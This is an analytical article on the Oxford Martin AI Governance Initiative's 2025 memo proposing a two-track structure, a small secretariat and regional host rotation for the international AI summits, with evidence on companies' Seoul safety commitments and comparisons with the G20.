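# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 Proposal for the Future of the AI Summits

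## The memo, its authors and the summits it set out to reform

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The next is in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no treaty or permanent office, and each host has largely shaped its own event. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo published a week before the Paris summit, proposed keeping the governance of the most capable AI systems at the centre of the summits and creating a light permanent structure to carry work over from one host to the next. Researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford led the memo's 30 authors.

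### Bletchley, Seoul and the plans for Paris

The British government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in frontier AI, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialised ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. (The memo defines its own term, "advanced AI", in nearly the same way.) They promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies of their own. The more tangible results came alongside the declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's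 Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several countries and leading developers agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Britain launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their risks, and the United States set up its own. The British government also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the evidence, which became the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

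In their *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers told the UK Parliament that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months. It became two days of talks in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. They added a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in an international network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a frontier model's risks become severe, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit. Chinese officials took part in person, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' agreement. Bengio's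 group had an interim edition of the scientific report ready for the meeting. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit.

Four of the memo's authors also wrote about the Paris plans in January 2025, drawing on what was known outside the French government. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, described a much larger event than the first two summits, with two summit days, two "Science Days", a "Cultural Weekend" and dozens of side events. France had invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, including artists. The agenda had five tracks (public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance), and the safety work of the earlier summits was now part of the trust track. No host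 had been named for the summit after Paris, although India's role as co-chair was a hint, and it was unclear whether the incoming Trump administration would engage. Velasco and colleagues saw some merit in the wider French programme but worried that, as rival forums multiplied, the summits would lose political attention and focus.

### What kind of document it is

The memo is a briefing for decision-makers in governments, international organisations and companies. Its authors describe it as a practical guide, "not an academic research paper". For each of five elements of a summit (who hosts, who staffs it, who attends, who sets the agenda, how often it meets), they set out three or four options and choose one or a mixture. They draw on their own research, comparisons with other international bodies, and an expert workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that included representatives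 of the organisers of earlier summits. The recommendations are therefore the considered judgement of people close to the process, not the results of a repeatable study.

The cover is dated January 2025, the Initiative's publication page gives 3 February 2025, and the authors posted the text to the preprint server arXiv only in December 2025. The memo describes the Paris summit as upcoming, though readers who find it on arXiv may mistake it for an assessment of that summit.

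The memo has 30 authors. Lucia Velasco, Charles Martinet, Henry de Zoete and Robert Trager, all of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are the primary authors, meaning that they contributed most to its direction and content. Trager, the initiative's co-director at the time, is also the senior author. Duncan Snidal, Ben Garfinkel, Kwan Yee Ng, Haydn Belfield and Don Wallace are main co-authors, and the other 21 are secondary co-authors. The memo includes a caveat that, given the number of authors, authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so it can't fairly be cited as the position of any individual author, such as Bengio, on a specific question like how to choose a host.

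De Zoete was the British prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led the UK's work on the Bletchley summit and on its AI Safety Institute, and was the UK's co-lead negotiator, or "sherpa", for Seoul. So when the memo calls the first two summits successful, one of its four primary authors is assessing his own work. Bengio is in a similar position, since he chairs the scientific report that the memo counts among the series' achievements. These ties are a reason to check the claims of success against outside evidence, but also to take the practical advice seriously, since few people know better how to organise such a summit in a few months.

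Snidal, a professor of international relations at Oxford, studies how states design their institutions, particularly informal international organisations such as the G20. The memo proposes turning the summits into something close to such an organisation.

Five authors work at Chinese institutions or at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Ng and Brian Tse are from Concordia; the others are Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies. Their involvement matters because the memo proposes a core group of leading AI countries as "Track 1" of the summits, and such a group would make little sense without China. However, none of the five speaks for the Chinese government in the memo.

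Two authors, Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, work at Google DeepMind, the only leading AI developer among the authors' employers. The memo proposes including leading AI companies in Track 1, or at least giving them observer status there. The title page lists the affiliation, which is relevant when judging the memo's case for including companies.

The follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), was published on 15 July 2026 and renews the case for the two tracks. Ten of its 14 authors had signed the original: Velasco, Martinet and Trager from the primary group, and Bengio, Barnhart, Julia Morse, Benjamin Prud'homme, Roxana Radu, Ranjit Lall and Duncan Cass-Beggs from the secondary one. Reed Schuler, Jonathan Barry, Stephen Casper and Daniel Zhang are new. De Zoete, the original's five main co-authors, and its five authors from Chinese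 institutions and Concordia AI are not listed on the update.

### Why the first summits worked, according to the memo

Velasco and colleagues say the summits succeeded early on because they filled a gap that other forums had left, met regularly without a formal framework, and moved governments and companies to act.

In its account of the summits' successes, the memo says briefly that they address what broader initiatives at the OECD, the G7 and the UN leave out. Dennis and colleagues give a better argument for this point, based on China's participation. The G7 and the OECD invite China only occasionally, and China does not regard them as legitimate places to settle global rules. The UN includes China but is poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. The summits were the only AI forum outside the UN in which China considered itself a founding member. If that is right,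 the summits filled a real gap, in who took part as much as in what was discussed. It also means that China's missing signature at Seoul was a bad sign for the series, as Dennis and colleagues recognised.

The memo's claim that a regular cadence is "essential" rests on one good example. In Seoul, companies made a pledge that was due by the next summit. A pledge with a deadline and an audience is worth more than one without them, and a one-off conference cannot provide either. But the memo draws on only two summits, held six months apart, and it also offers a rival explanation for their success. It says the early hosts had expertise in AI safety that later hosts might not share to the same degree, and that the model relied heavily on the hosts' ability to organise complex events quickly and secure commitments. Bletchley and Seoul may have worked because Britain helped run both.

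The remaining claim, that the summits led to action, matters most, because a forum that fills a gap and meets on schedule but changes nothing is not worth reforming. There is decent evidence that governments acted. Between the Bletchley summit and 2025, they set up safety institutes, and ten members joined the institutes' network. Companies acted too. Seven leading developers published safety policies five days before Bletchley opened, after the British government had published an overview of good safety practice. Velasco and colleagues also write that the summits "empowered internal safety teams" at the companies, but they cite no evidence for this, and it would be hard for an outsider to check. Anyone can check whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul, although the memo came out a week before the deadline, too early for a full check.

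### How many companies kept their Seoul commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, asked each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks in time for the French summit. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk under the threshold. The pledge is voluntary, and the text does not assign anyone to check compliance.

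The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline of 10 February 2025 and found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not fully met the pledge. Six received an F. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and the group found the risk thresholds vague at every company. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, broke down the group's findings in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short. Unlike the number of missing documents, the letter grades are one group's opinion about quality.

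Later counts look better. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in December 2025 that 12 companies had published frameworks. By then the pledge had 20 signatories. Three days before the Paris summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the British government had updated the list, which now included significantly more Chinese companies. Two of the 12 companies with frameworks, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after the original 16 signatories, so ten of the original group had published. Of the other six, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing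 that qualified.

The newest figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades nine large developers, seven of which signed in Seoul. Five of those seven have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral still had not, 16 months after the deadline. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and the other three as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answers.

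Most signatories did publish a framework, though many were late. The summits cannot account for all of this, since the first such policy dates from September 2023, before any summit had taken place. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered only three policies. The number rose to 12 over the next 16 months, a period that included a public deadline, which is about what one would expect if the Seoul pledge had worked. But legal pressure grew over the same period. California now requires large developers to write and publish a framework, and the EU has a code of practice with similar demands. Velasco and colleagues argue that the EU code builds on the summit commitments, which would give the summits some credit for it too. For frameworks from late 2025 onwards, the effect of the pledge cannot really be separated from that of the law.

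The frameworks are weaker in their content. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute is not neutral, since it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and it employed one of the memo's authors. But two of its seven reviewers, Trager and Zeng, had signed the memo and had no obvious reason to understate what the summits had achieved. The retreat affects the strongest sentence in the Seoul text, the one about not developing or deploying a model at all. It may not count as a breach, because the companies had reserved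 the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they told the public and gave their reasons.

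## What the summits should be for and who should take part

Velasco and colleagues want the summits to concentrate on "advanced AI", which they define, much as the Bletchley declaration defined frontier AI, as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones "today". They evidently mean the threshold to rise as AI improves, because a footnote in the memo includes "subsequent generations" and compares systems with the most powerful ones available. Read literally, "today" would fix the threshold at January 2025, and more systems would meet it every year. With a rising threshold, oddly, a model can count as advanced one year and not the next without having become any less dangerous.

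The memo also gives no test for which models meet its definition. Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that there was "no agreed way of determining whether a model is 'frontier' or not". A table in the memo lists "FLOP?", the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a possible criterion for membership, but the memo goes no further. This vagueness is tolerable in a discussion forum, since diplomats can talk about frontier models without agreeing exactly which ones qualify, but it would matter more if the definition determined who could take part.

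### Three possible scopes

The narrowest scope in the memo covers only the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. Governments may find this too negative because it sidelines what the technology could do for them. A middle scope, as at Seoul, adds the opportunities of advanced AI, such as faster scientific discovery, and the question of how to share access fairly. Velasco and colleagues name no drawback to this option. The widest scope, which they associate with Paris, adds topics that are not specific to the most capable systems, such as general cybersecurity and misinformation. They doubt that all of these need coordination at this level. They also fear that a wide scope would bring in many more technology companies and entangle the summits in disputes like those over social media.

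The proposal's own plan is closest to the middle scope. Track 1 would work on the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 on using it in the public interest. Track 2's scope is loosely defined, however. The host would set its agenda, and the proposal describes its subject sometimes as the opportunities of advanced AI and sometimes as those of AI in general. A host could therefore include a session on the future of work. The main protection for the core subject is the advice to concentrate political declarations on Track 1.

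The argument for this focus is that a clear scope helps a forum avoid duplication, attract participants and make progress, and that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems.

Velasco and colleagues support their case for a clear scope by citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out substances that deplete the ozone layer. They attribute its success partly to its well-defined subject. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of defining advanced AI. The protocol's negotiators could list the chemicals they wanted to phase out, and a listed chemical stays the same from year to year, whereas AI systems keep changing.

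Velasco gives a more practical reason in *The AI Summit Series*, a separate piece written before Paris for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Senior officials and company leaders already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN events to attend, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. Those who do come can't engage deeply with five workstreams at once. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, made a similar complaint as the New Delhi summit opened, calling it "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. However, some breadth evidently doesn't prevent results, since Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and still produced the companies' safety pledge.

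The claim about the gap was fair in January 2025 and mostly still is. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer rivals. G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies in June 2026. China has persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. None of these is devoted to governing the most capable models, but they compete with the summits for the same people's time.

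Even so, the conclusion also depends on powerful governments wanting somebody to fill the gap. Velasco and colleagues don't argue for this premise when they compare scopes. They treat the focus on advanced AI as a "foundational premise", so all three of their options include it, and they never consider a different purpose for the summits. Leicht proposes one in *What AI Summits Are For*, an essay published before the New Delhi summit. Leicht argues that international governance is so far from what is politically possible that the summits would do better as a place to discuss national AI strategies.

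### Who would sit in each track

The memo compares four ways of deciding who attends.

| Method | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The host chooses | Flexibility and quick decisions | Attendance varies from summit to summit, and the host may seem to play favourites |
| Fixed criteria | Continuity, focused talks and a clear path for others to join | A few powerful states may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree on |
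| A permanent core group plus the host's guests | Continuity with some variety | Tension between members and guests |
| Open to all countries | Inclusion and broad legitimacy | Difficult decisions and watered-down results |

Velasco and colleagues recommend a core group chosen by fixed criteria, plus guests. Countries that meet the criteria would form Track 1 and negotiate agreements on advanced AI. A broader set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee of Track 1 members, would join Track 2. This structure is meant to combine the focus of a small group with the legitimacy of a large one. In the 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues add that growing public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

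One precedent is the Bletchley agreement on testing models, which came from a smaller group of leaders who met on the second day. The same group met again at Seoul, but its declaration there was not signed by China. The early summits are therefore decent evidence that a small group can agree, but much weaker evidence that it can do so with China included.

The memo suggests four criteria for Track 1 members: how capable a country is in AI, whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers, how concentrated its expert talent is, and whether it has rules for AI or is working on them. It joins the four with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a country must meet all of them. The group would review the criteria periodically. The memo uses them to suggest 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain,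 the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

All 16 on the list were at Bletchley. Another 13 countries were there but are not on the list, including every African and Latin American participant: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile. Europe is better represented, with seats for the EU and five of its member states.

The proposal leaves several questions open, including what role companies should have. The summary proposes adding the leading AI labs to Track 1, with observer status as a fallback if only countries can be members. The chapter on participation makes companies observers from the start, while the closing table of recommendations places them in the core group that handles "in-depth discussions and decision-making". The difference matters because governments can ask an observer to leave while they discuss how to regulate it, whereas a full participant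 helps to decide.

It is also unclear who would apply the criteria to choose the founding members, who could then assess later candidates. Every government near the borderline has a stake in that first choice.

Civil society has no defined place in either track. Velasco and colleagues call its perspectives essential and mention the French working groups as one way to include it, but their recommendations give it no role. Velasco's GovAI piece suggests equal representation for different kinds of stakeholders on planning committees and working groups, with governments making the final decision. It proposes no core group of countries, so the summits would be narrow in subject but not in membership. This would avoid some of the problems Track 1 could create.

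### How Switzerland would fare

Switzerland took part in the Bletchley summit but is not on the suggested list. Whether it meets the criteria, on the evidence available in late 2026, depends heavily on details that the memo leaves open.

Switzerland has a respectable case on capabilities. In July 2026 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5, the latest version of a language model trained on a public supercomputer in Lugano. The centre calls Apertus one of the largest fully open models in the world (CSCS, 2026). But the model's main attraction is transparency rather than performance equal to the strongest commercial systems, so it probably falls outside the memo's definition of advanced AI.

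Switzerland's case is weakest on jurisdiction over leading developers, since none of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul pledge is Swiss. But none is Italian, Spanish or Dutch either, and those three countries are on the list.

Talent looks like Switzerland's best criterion. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its annual AI Index, Switzerland and Singapore led the world in 2025 with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants. Italy had 22.43, the lowest figure among the countries shown. But Italy has more of these specialists in total, roughly 13,000 in a population of about 59 million, compared with roughly 10,000 in Switzerland's population of about 9 million. The memo's term "concentration" suggests a per-capita measure, but the memo doesn't specify one.

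Switzerland would meet the regulation criterion on a generous reading of "developing regulatory frameworks". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), confirms that the country has no overarching AI law. In February 2025, days after the memo came out, the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, and it plans to consult on a draft act in spring 2027.

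Switzerland qualifies if meeting any one criterion is enough, but not if jurisdiction over a leading developer is essential, in which case several countries on the list should be excluded too. The criteria also leave out convening, which is arguably what Switzerland does best. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records broad agreement among Swiss contributors that the country's advantage lies in "trusted convening" rather than scale. Velasco and colleagues value this too, writing that the choice of host should favour neutral venues.

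As a country outside Track 1, Switzerland could accept an invitation to Track 2 and speak there about AI in the public interest. It could also apply to join the core group when the criteria came up for review. It could not help set the Track 1 agenda or negotiate Track 1 agreements. It also could not vote on hosts or bid to host, because the memo reserves both for Track 1 members. Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, would therefore have been ineligible to host under the proposed rules unless the core group had admitted it first.

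### Links to the UN and the safety institutes

The memo's sixth recommendation is that the summits engage regularly with the UN and the AISI Network. The summits and the UN would align meeting schedules, share information and divide the work. The summits would deal with advanced AI, while the UN pursued the broader agenda of its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Velasco and colleagues expect this arrangement to make both more legitimate. The AISI Network would give the summits technical expertise that diplomats lack.

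They are wary of relying too heavily on the network because China is not a member. If the summits depended on its work, China and other non-members might feel excluded and lose interest. The worry is reasonable, since Dennis and colleagues had made Chinese engagement one of their measures of success for Paris. The network's ten members, all except Kenya, are also on the suggested Track 1 list. If the core group took its agenda from the network, most of the group would have had a say in that agenda, but China would not.

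The two texts differ on how closely the summits should work with the safety institutes. In the GovAI piece, Velasco wants the summit agenda "closely aligned" with the institutes' work and suggests that the summits help them set a shared research agenda and develop common tests. The memo proposes only that the summits engage with the institutes' network and explore ways for it to work with countries outside it.

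That caution still seems right. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the British member institute, lists the same ten members. But the network may find it easier to share its recent work with other countries than to admit them as members. In 2026 it completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators of AI models, which anyone can read and use. Technical documents have spread this way before. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that risk categories from the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law.

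### Objections to the design

Velasco and colleagues raise the objection that a focus on advanced AI could divide the field artificially. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point before Bletchley, when it urged policymakers to keep a wide variety of systems in scope because existing ones were already causing significant harm. Velasco and colleagues reply that advanced AI poses unique challenges and that countries need some coherence as their rules multiply, but they assert this more than they argue for it. A better defence is that the division applies only to a summit's timetable, so governments can still regulate ordinary AI at home and discuss it elsewhere. However, the design has no clear place for some harms. Harm from a mediocre hiring algorithm, for example, is too ordinary for Track 1 and doesn't fit well in Track 2, which is devoted to opportunities. A host could include it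 under AI's "broader implications for society", but it would be unlikely to lead to a declaration.

Another objection is that a small club lacks legitimacy. The memo responds that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI issues, and that Track 2 would give them a voice in the summits too. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which civil society receives more invitations to speak but has little part in setting agendas or making decisions. The two tracks would still put many governments in the same position. How much this matters depends on what Track 1 does. If its members agree to test their own companies' models more carefully, outsiders have little reason to object. But the memo also gives Track 1 the task of "regulatory convergence",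 and rules that the largest markets share tend to affect everyone else.

The strongest objection is that the most important countries may not want the forum. Speaking for the United States in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). China is building its own organisation. Velasco and colleagues concede that political will matters more than any institutional design, but their design cannot create it, and a Track 1 without the United States would lack the government with authority over most of the leading developers.

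The US may still cooperate through the summits, which are a forum for dialogue and have no power to impose rules. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the US endorsement of the New Delhi declaration as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation. Tanner and colleagues also describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order suggests that the administration has some interest in the risks of these models, whatever its view of global governance.

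Two commentaries from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drew opposite lessons after the Paris summit. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet took up the two-track idea as a first option for returning the summits to responsible governance. If that failed, they suggested a new forum modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where exchanging technical knowledge about civilian uses helped open a Cold War dialogue on nuclear risks.

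RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals or to combine extreme risks with other issues there, because this would likely cause confusion and dilute agreements. It proposed dedicated security channels instead, starting with the United States and Britain and later including other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected a narrow focus on the most advanced models to suit Washington better than broad regulation, which supports the case for Track 1. With its own members and agenda, Track 1 is already close to being a dedicated security channel. However, it would still depend on the summit's host for time and attention, and a host with other priorities could give it little of either.

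## How the summits should be hosted, staffed and scheduled

Velasco and colleagues centre their design on a trade-off between continuity and each host's freedom to shape its own summit. With fixed rules and permanent staff, officials are less likely to lose track of what was agreed the year before. A secretariat could handle logistics, keep records and track commitments, which would especially help countries with few officials to spare. But hosting appeals to presidents and prime ministers partly because they can adapt the summit to national industry and politics. If more rules limit that freedom, they may invest less in the summit, and sherpas rely on leaders' backing when they press other countries for commitments.

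The evidence that the hosts' freedom won this backing is weak. Velasco and colleagues concede that the determination of host leaders, such as Britain's and France's, might explain it equally well, and those leaders might have pushed just as hard under stricter rules.

Usually countries sign a treaty, the treaty creates an organisation, and the organisation's secretariat convenes the meetings. The annual UN climate conferences (COPs) work this way. The AI summits began with the meetings, so a permanent institution would have to grow out of them, which Velasco and colleagues call a "reverse" path. This path costs little at the start and lets governments find out whether the summits are useful before paying for a secretariat. The harder negotiations come later, when there are more countries and issues to accommodate.

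Snidal, one of the memo's main co-authors, has studied how often this happens. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) identified 149 informal intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. They define these as groups of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly without a treaty or a secretariat. By 2017, 21 of them had added a permanent secretariat, four had adopted a treaty, and 11 had done both, including ASEAN and the Arctic Council. 94 were still informal, at an average age of 19 years, and 19 had ended without a replacement.

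About one in five groups acquired a secretariat, and most of the rest survived without one. The true survival rate is probably lower, since researchers are less likely to find groups that met twice and then stopped. The memo's case for a secretariat also depends on whether governments follow up on their promises, rather than on whether they keep meeting, as the G7 has for half a century.

### Choosing a host

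Hosts currently come forward informally. Swiss officials told an online meeting that the United Arab Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Velasco and colleagues compare four more orderly methods:

- Core members could take turns on a fixed schedule, as in the G7. This is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready.
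- Countries could bid and members vote, an idea taken from the COPs. A bid is a sign of commitment, but the method favours rich countries and can create political tension.
- World regions could take turns, as in the G20, the forum of major economies. This spreads hosting more widely, though some regions have far more capacity than others.
- Two countries could share the work, as Britain and South Korea did for Seoul, at the risk of deadlock if they disagree.

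The proposal combines the second and third options. Regions would take turns hosting, the Track 1 countries in the region would bid, and Track 1 as a whole would choose the winner two years ahead. The long notice is the most clearly useful part. G20 governments, which have much more experience of rotating hosts, want long notice too. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), an official assessment based largely on a survey of members, recommends settling the order of future hosts as far in advance as possible.

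The regional rotation fits badly with the rule that only Track 1 countries may host. Of the 16 members suggested for Track 1, seven are in Europe, six are in the Asia-Pacific, two are in North America and one, the United Arab Emirates, is in the Middle East. Countries in Europe and the Asia-Pacific could compete to host, but the Emirates would be unopposed. Africa, which Velasco and colleagues give as an example of a region that might host, would have no eligible candidate, and neither would Latin America. Their summary says that regions should rotate "when feasible", which may be meant to cover such cases. But a rotation that skips both regions would do little for global representation, which is the main reason to rotate.

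### A small core team

The lightest option for a secretariat leaves nearly everything to the host, perhaps with help from a troika of the previous, current and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but records get lost and the quality of the work varies. An independent office, like the one the OECD provides for the Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental initiative, offers the most continuity. However, it takes money and long negotiations to set up, and housing it in a body like the OECD can reduce trust in it, since China, for example, is not a member. Velasco and colleagues choose a hybrid, in which a small core team stays on between summits and each host adds its own staff. The core team could grow if the summit series did.

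How much such a team could do depends on its centralisation and independence. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis that Snidal co-supervised, defines centralisation as having a stable structure with administrative support, and independence as being able to act separately from member states. An organisation needs only centralisation to keep records, circulate information and give negotiators a stable setting. Enforcement depends mainly on independence, because a report of a broken promise is credible only if its source is neutral.

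By this standard, the core team would keep good records of commitments but enforce them poorly. It could list the companies that had published a safety framework by the deadline, but it would struggle to report that the framework of the host country's leading AI company was inadequate, because half of the office would work for that country's government.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid needs continuing funds, but they don't say who would provide them, who would employ the staff, or where the team would have its legal home. The answers would largely determine how independent the team was. For example, a team that relied on each host for its budget would be in a weak position to remind that host of last year's promises.

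Governments have already turned down something similar. Hagebölling recounts that in 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, suggested a small G20 secretariat, based in and chaired by the country holding the presidency and possibly staffed by officials on loan from member countries. President Sarkozy of France had earlier proposed a permanent one. China, Canada, South Korea and Brazil were sympathetic to a secretariat, but the United States, Japan and Italy, all of which are on the memo's list for Track 1, opposed formalising the group. The leaders acknowledged Cameron's report but insisted on keeping the G20 informal and under their own direction, and did not pursue the idea. More recently, 80% of members told the South African G20 Presidency that the current level of informality was appropriate, so opinion does not seem to have changed much.

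The memo's example of a hybrid secretariat is the OECD's work for the G20, which it describes as controversial. The match is poor in any case. The OECD supports the G20 from outside, as the IMF, the World Bank and several other organisations do, and it is not a team that passes from host to host. Still, it is decent evidence that a standing body can keep work going between summits. The G20 review includes the two organisations' joint framework on tax avoidance by multinationals among the initiatives that people widely credit with turning G20 commitments into tangible progress. (The OECD helped prepare the review, so some caution is in order.)

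The OECD's involvement is more contentious on subjects that divide the major powers. Hagebölling gives the example of excess steel capacity, a heavily politicised issue between the United States and China, where the OECD's reputation as a "Western" organisation is a handicap. Advanced AI governance probably resembles steel more than tax in this respect.

The summits may not need a core team. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, argue that secretariats made sense when international communication was slow and expensive, because experts and diplomats had to be in the same place. National ministries can now deal with each other directly. But they note that small countries often still rely on international organisations for technical help. If so, a secretariat would matter least to the well-resourced countries of Track 1, which would presumably have to approve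 it.

### Who sets the agenda

So far, each host has set the agenda. This gives the host a strong reason to make the summit succeed, but topics shift from year to year and unfinished work can be dropped. Velasco and colleagues consider three alternatives. Parallel workstreams, as in the G20 and the French plans for Paris, bring in more expertise but are hard to coordinate. Three successive hosts could plan together ("coordinated succession"), though the largest might dominate. Or an international steering committee could set priorities, as in the Global Partnership on AI, though they warn that members from outside government can end up with only a token role.

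It is hard to tell which option the memo recommends. Both summary tables recommend coordinated succession. The agenda chapter instead proposes a multi-year roadmap run by a steering committee of Track 1 members, which would set the Track 1 agenda while the host set the Track 2 agenda. The executive summary combines the two, with a troika that "will also contribute" and a Track 1 committee that decides. These would be compatible if the troika drafted the agenda and the committee approved it, but the memo doesn't specify this. The choice determines whether three governments or about 16 would control the agenda.

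The model for coordinated succession is the European Union, where three countries that hold the six-month presidency in turn agree on an 18-month programme. With annual summits, 18 months would cover only one or two hosts, so the AI summits would need a longer plan. The three EU countries also start planning before any of their presidencies begins, whereas in a troika one member has already held its summit and has less at stake in the next one. The EU presidencies also have the support of a large permanent secretariat, which the AI summits lack.

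The G20 is a better test because its troika has operated without a secretariat. It has had some success in passing on knowledge, as when Turkey received the archives, talking points and advocacy plan from Australia on taking over the presidency. But the G20's record on continuity is mediocre. Only 45% of members told the South African G20 Presidency that the rotating presidency and troika had followed up effectively on past commitments, while 40% were neutral and 15% disagreed. The figures were the same for whether handovers worked.

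Hagebölling's count of G20 commitments gives another reason for doubt. In 2008, 88% of them concerned four subjects closely tied to the financial crisis. By 2017 that share had fallen to 23%, and the number of issue areas had tripled. The members may well have wanted a broader forum, but the troika did not keep it to its original subject, and the memo's proposal depends on its own arrangements doing this for the AI summits.

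A troika probably works best when its members already want similar things. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the G20 presidency one after another from 2022 to 2025 and coordinated through the troika, although Mukherjee and Arkalji write in *How the Global South Shaped the G20 and Global Governance* that continuity "was not easy" even then. The presidency then passed to the United States, a handover that the Global Solutions Initiative's *The G20 in Transition* describes as "an ideological rupture rather than a routine rotation". South Africa and the United States were both in the troika, but it did not resolve their differences.

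Some G20 members would like the troika to agree on shared goals for several years at a time, much as Velasco and colleagues propose. Many others object that this would interfere with each presidency's right to set its own agenda. After nearly two decades of leaders' summits, the G20 has not resolved this trade-off, which the memo's proposal is meant to manage.

### How often to meet

Velasco and colleagues recommend one main summit a year, with an interim meeting for technical experts and ministers from the core group. The interim meeting would review progress on earlier promises, discuss an interim edition of the scientific report, and prepare for the next summit. They prefer this to summits roughly every six months, which would give leaders more contact but strain the organisers and leave little time to carry anything out. They also prefer it to an annual summit supported only by online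 meetings and working groups, which might respond too slowly to rapid developments in AI. They see the main drawback as the risk that countries left out of the interim meeting may feel like second-class participants.

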